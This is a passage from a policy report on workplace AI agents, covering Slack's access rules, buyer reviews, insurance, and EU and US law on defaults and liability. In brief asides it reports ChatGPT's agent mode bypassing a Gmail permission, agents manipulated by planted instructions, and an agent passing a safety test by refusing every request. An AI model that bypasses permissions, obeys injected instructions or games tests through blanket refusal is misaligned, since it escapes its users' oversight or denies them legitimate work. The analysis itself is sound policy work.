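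Apple has exempted its own advertising from its rules and Facebook has favoured its biggest developers, so platforms do apply their rules unequally. The evidence on Slack is incomplete, because its developer guide covers only outside apps and a buyer can't use it to check whether Slackbot faces the same limits on storage and search. Slack blocked stored indexes before its own alternative was widely available, which is the strongest evidence that it excluded competitors. The strongest evidence against this is that it has since helped several direct competitors into its channels.

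### Pushing users towards unofficial connections

Strict rules could backfire if they lead people to connect agents in less secure ways. An employee could let a browser agent sign in to Slack as them. The agent could then access everything the employee can open, without needing the API's separate permissions. ChatGPT's agent mode bypassed the Gmail permission in a similar way when Michael and Roesner tested it.

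Another route is to build an internal app. Slack doesn't put these apps through its Marketplace review, yet they can read messages thousands of times faster than a new commercial app outside the Marketplace. Slack seems to have expected vendors to exploit this, because its terms forbid vendors from giving customers a template for a "custom" app that connects to the vendor's product.

There is no good evidence that Slack's restrictions have pushed many users onto these routes. Illumio's survey found agents and tools connecting to systems without security approval, but it didn't cover the reasons, and people also skip approval when official connections are available. Comparing the number of internal apps and browser agents in Slack before and after May 2025 would provide better evidence, preferably among customers who had used Glean or Dust. Slack could probably count the apps, but a browser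 agent signed in as an employee may be hard to distinguish from the employee.

### Separating safety from exclusion

Common permission standards would make unequal rules easier to spot. MCP gives agents a shared way to connect but doesn't settle what they may do once connected. Salesforce's Agent Identity can separate permission to draft an email from permission to send it, whereas the write permission in Slack's search guide simply lets an app post messages. If every platform used the same categories, such as "read public messages", "draft" and "send", an administrator could set one policy for all agents and see which agents a platform had exempted.

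A standard wouldn't stop a platform owner from refusing access. To prevent that, the owner would have to be required to offer outside agents the same permissions as its own, on the same conditions. Germany's competition authority took this approach with Apple, allowing strict rules if they applied equally. An independent body could also do the security review, so that the owner wouldn't be judging its own competitors. Given Anderson's experience with the Common Criteria, that body would need funding that didn't depend on pleasing the vendors it reviewed.

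Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents controlled by dominant platforms, or by companies trying to replace them, will probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want people to have "agent advocates" that users control and that serve users' interests. This would require public access to computing power and capable AI models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to keep platforms from blocking competitors.

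Their proposal addresses whom an agent serves, which a permission standard does not specify. It is harder to apply at work, because an employee and an employer may want different things from the same agent. An agent acting as the employee's advocate might keep a copy of the employee's messages for a future dispute, while the employer wants those messages to stay in Slack. Like any other agent, it can also be manipulated by planted instructions. Opening platforms to more agents would therefore still require somebody to set minimum limits on what those agents can read, send and delete.

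## What buyers and laws require

Buyers and governments can set minimum limits on agents too. A large buyer can refuse an agent with loose settings, and a government can regulate the settings or make vendors pay for damage their agents cause. Buyers seem to have had more effect on agents than governments so far, partly because the main laws have barely begun to apply.

### How a large organisation approves an agent

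Suppose a company with 5,000 employees wants an agent to chase late invoices. It would typically take four steps before giving the agent to everyone:

1. **Security review.** The security team asks the vendor for certificates and sends a questionnaire about where data goes and which systems the agent can change.
2. **Contract.** Lawyers negotiate how long the vendor may keep data, how quickly it must report a breach and how much it will pay if the agent causes a loss.
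3. **Audit logs.** Administrators check that they can see which invoices the agent opened, which emails it sent and who asked it to.
4. **Pilot.** A small team tries the agent for a few weeks, perhaps with sending turned off.

Some vendors seem to take these reviews into account when setting defaults. Anthropic delayed making automated review the default for Enterprise customers, and GitHub made an exception for models outside its data retention agreement. This evidence is indirect, because neither company has said that a particular customer demanded the stricter setting.

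Small teams can skip all four steps. Someone in a five-person firm may enter a card number and accept the standard terms, and an employee of a large company can do the same with a personal account. Some of the unapproved connections in Illumio's survey may have started this way. These users may also get looser defaults sooner, as they did with Anthropic's automated review.

### What vendors tell buyers

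Even a careful review depends on what the vendor discloses. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments give to vendors. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor answered the question about performance by saying its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which is a reason to buy the product but doesn't measure how often it goes wrong.

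Some buyers didn't want more detail. A finance specialist in one city's management said they didn't care about the programming, only "how does it solve the problem?" Others wanted technical information, but their agencies often lacked the expertise to interpret it. Many buyers relied on SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates, which cover how a company runs its systems. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for how an AI model behaves. A vendor could therefore hold both and still sell an agent that emails forty customers without asking first.

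Private buyers may learn more, because a company negotiating a large contract can ask questions in confidence. The forms were voluntary and many were public, so vendors had reason to withhold information. The vendors interviewed were also small, with at most 200 employees, and sold products such as survey analysis. But the study supports Anderson's argument that the market won't reward safety that buyers can't see.

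### Insurance

Insurers could push buyers to look more closely at agents' safety settings. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A business with such an exclusion would pay for more of its own losses, so it would have a reason to want stricter settings. But the exclusion applies however strict the agent's settings are, so a business doesn't get more coverage by choosing a careful vendor.

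An insurer could affect defaults more directly by setting a condition, such as covering losses from an agent only if a person approves every payment above $1,000. Insurers have set similar conditions for cyberattack coverage by requiring customers to use a second login step. If many insurers required the same approval for agents, vendors would have a good reason to make it the default.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

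The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest of these laws to regulating defaults. It requires manufacturers to sell products with a "secure by default configuration", unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. An administrator can still loosen a standard product's settings after the sale.

The Act sets general requirements rather than listing secure settings. Manufacturers assess the risks of their own products and decide how to meet the requirements. Two are especially relevant to agents. A product must limit the ways an attacker can get in, and it must process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. An agent that searches every public channel might have trouble meeting the second, although its vendor could argue that its purpose is to answer questions about the whole company. The Act also covers prompt injection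 better than ordinary mistakes, such as sending a reminder to a customer who has already paid.

#### Which agents it covers

The Act covers software that customers install, along with any remote processing the software needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives cloud computing as the typical example of remote processing. The European Commission published guidance on these boundaries in July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the guidance includes browser extensions but leaves out web applications that people use only through a browser, unless they support another product. Applied to agents, the rules probably work like this:

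| Type of agent | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent installed on a developer's computer | Yes |
| Browser extension that acts on web pages | Yes |
| Agent built into the same vendor's desktop app | Yes, including cloud processing the app needs |
| Agent used only through a website | Probably not |
| Outside company's agent that works in Slack from its own servers | Probably not |

The last row means that Salesforce's Slackbot could fall under the Act as part of Slack's desktop app, while Claude Tag might not, even though both work in the same channel. Cloud services outside the Act may come under a separate directive, NIS2, if the provider is medium-sized or larger. But NIS2 covers how organisations manage their own cybersecurity risks and doesn't require secure defaults in what they sell.

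#### Checks and dates

According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, most manufacturers can declare their own compliance with the Act. Standalone browsers are in a stricter class and need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows a recognised standard or certification scheme. A product's core function determines its class, so an office agent that can also browse the web would probably not be in the stricter class.

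Outside assessment has some of the weaknesses that Anderson found in the Common Criteria. The manufacturer chooses the assessor, though the Act prevents it from applying to several at once. The manufacturer can also generally keep the assessor's report private. Manufacturers must warn users about foreseeable uses that could create significant risks, but they give their full technical file only to the authorities.

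Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The customer doesn't receive this money and still bears the loss unless a contract or another law shifts it to someone else.

The rule on defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard explains that an update can count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for instance by changing where data flows. Agents change so often that many could lose the exemption quickly, but a vendor might delay this by writing a very broad initial risk assessment.

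Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) calls this the Act's first hard deadline. The reporting requirement might not have applied to EchoLeak, since Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used that flaw. There is no public example yet of a vendor tightening an agent's default because of the Act, which isn't surprising a year before its rule on defaults applies.

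### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. It treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, so it could apply to Claude Tag as well as to an installed agent. The rules start on 9 December 2026.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. The directive would therefore do little for the finance team or its customers:

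- If the agent deletes the company's ledger, the company can't claim.
- If it sends the customer list to a stranger, the people on the list can't claim under this directive, though they may have rights under data protection law.
- If it deletes an employee's family photos from a laptop, the employee might be able to claim, unless a free backup exists.

Someone who lost emails as Summer Yue did would have no claim if they also used the mailbox for work. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt, which could rule out claims over OpenClaw.

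For the few losses the directive covers, a vendor can't use a contract to exclude its liability, or avoid it by blaming an attacker who exploited a weakness in the product. The vendor also remains responsible for updates it controls, so loosening a default after the sale wouldn't protect it. The directive doesn't prescribe any default, but if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court must presume the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. From December 2027, an insecure default that violates the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant in court.

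Countries have to put the directive into effect through national laws, and most hadn't finished by late summer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more had draft laws. Older products mostly stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

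In an ordinary office, the directive only slightly increases the vendor's share of the losses, because most losses fall on businesses. A business has to rely mainly on its contract. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit on what the vendor will pay, but small ones usually accept the vendor's terms.

### The AI Act and ordinary office work

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general rules for AI systems and models apply to them, but the Commission's views on agents are still preliminary. In April, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covered agents mainly as general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

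Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required vendors to design agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* says the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction. A customer could therefore have to be given this notice when they first talk to an agent about a late invoice. The rule wouldn't limit which accounts the agent can read or make it ask before sending a message.

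The Act's stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a July 2026 amendment under which these rules start in December 2027 for uses like hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An agent that only chases invoices from other companies would probably not count as high-risk. But most office agents can do many kinds of work, including sorting job applications. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk if its vendor doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertising shows the agent ranking job candidates.

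The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind the courts. If they are adopted as written, many vendors may find it cheaper to exclude hiring from all their materials than to redesign the agent. A customer who then used the agent for hiring anyway could take on the provider's legal duties, while the agent's default would stay the same.

### Voluntary standards and enforcement in the United States

Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. The Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched in May 2024, is voluntary and covers software defaults. Companies including Microsoft and Google promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords and encouraging a second login step.

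None of the seven goals in the Secure by Design pledge, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers what an AI agent may read or do without approval. Companies faced no penalty for missing the goals, and they reported their own progress. The first signers' year to show progress ended in May 2025, before most of today's workplace agents existed. Two of the officials who had led the programme left CISA in April 2025.

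Early in 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that many companies follow voluntarily, asked for advice on securing agents and then began an initiative on agent standards. Buyers who now ask for SOC 2 reports could ask for compliance with a NIST standard instead. This might affect defaults more than the pledge has, even though NIST can't fine vendors or compensate customers.

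Consumer protection law mostly punishes false claims. The FTC's case against Zoom, for example, didn't challenge the company's default of allowing meetings without passwords. In 2024 the agency acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. If this pattern holds, a vendor would risk more by promising approval prompts that didn't appear than by disclosing that its agent sends email without asking. The FTC can also challenge practices as unfair, but a customer who loses data doesn't automatically get money back.

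### Would stricter laws only add more clicks?

Anthropic's study of human testers suggests that a law requiring a person's approval for every important action could do very little to make agents safer. A vendor could comply by showing a prompt that nobody reads, and then blame the user for approving the action.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. A vendor therefore couldn't escape the stricter rules by adding an "approve" button. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires human oversight that accounts for people's tendency to trust machines too much.

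A law can also require a result and let the vendor decide how to achieve it, as the Cyber Resilience Act does with secure defaults. Suppose regulators required a default that stops 80% of dangerous actions in a standard test. Automated review would have passed in Anthropic's study, where manual approval would have failed badly, but it would have failed in the harder test by Ji and colleagues.

How well a rule like this worked would depend on who wrote the test and how closely the test resembled real work. Most existing tests cover coding, and a vendor allowed to choose its own test would have a reason to choose an easy one. The test would also have to count harmless requests that the agent blocked, because otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every request.

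For some actions, a law could instead make mistakes easier to undo, for example by requiring agents to hold outgoing emails for ten minutes by default. Someone could then cancel forty reminders after noticing that the customer list was out of date. This wouldn't add a click for each email, but it would help only if somebody noticed in time.
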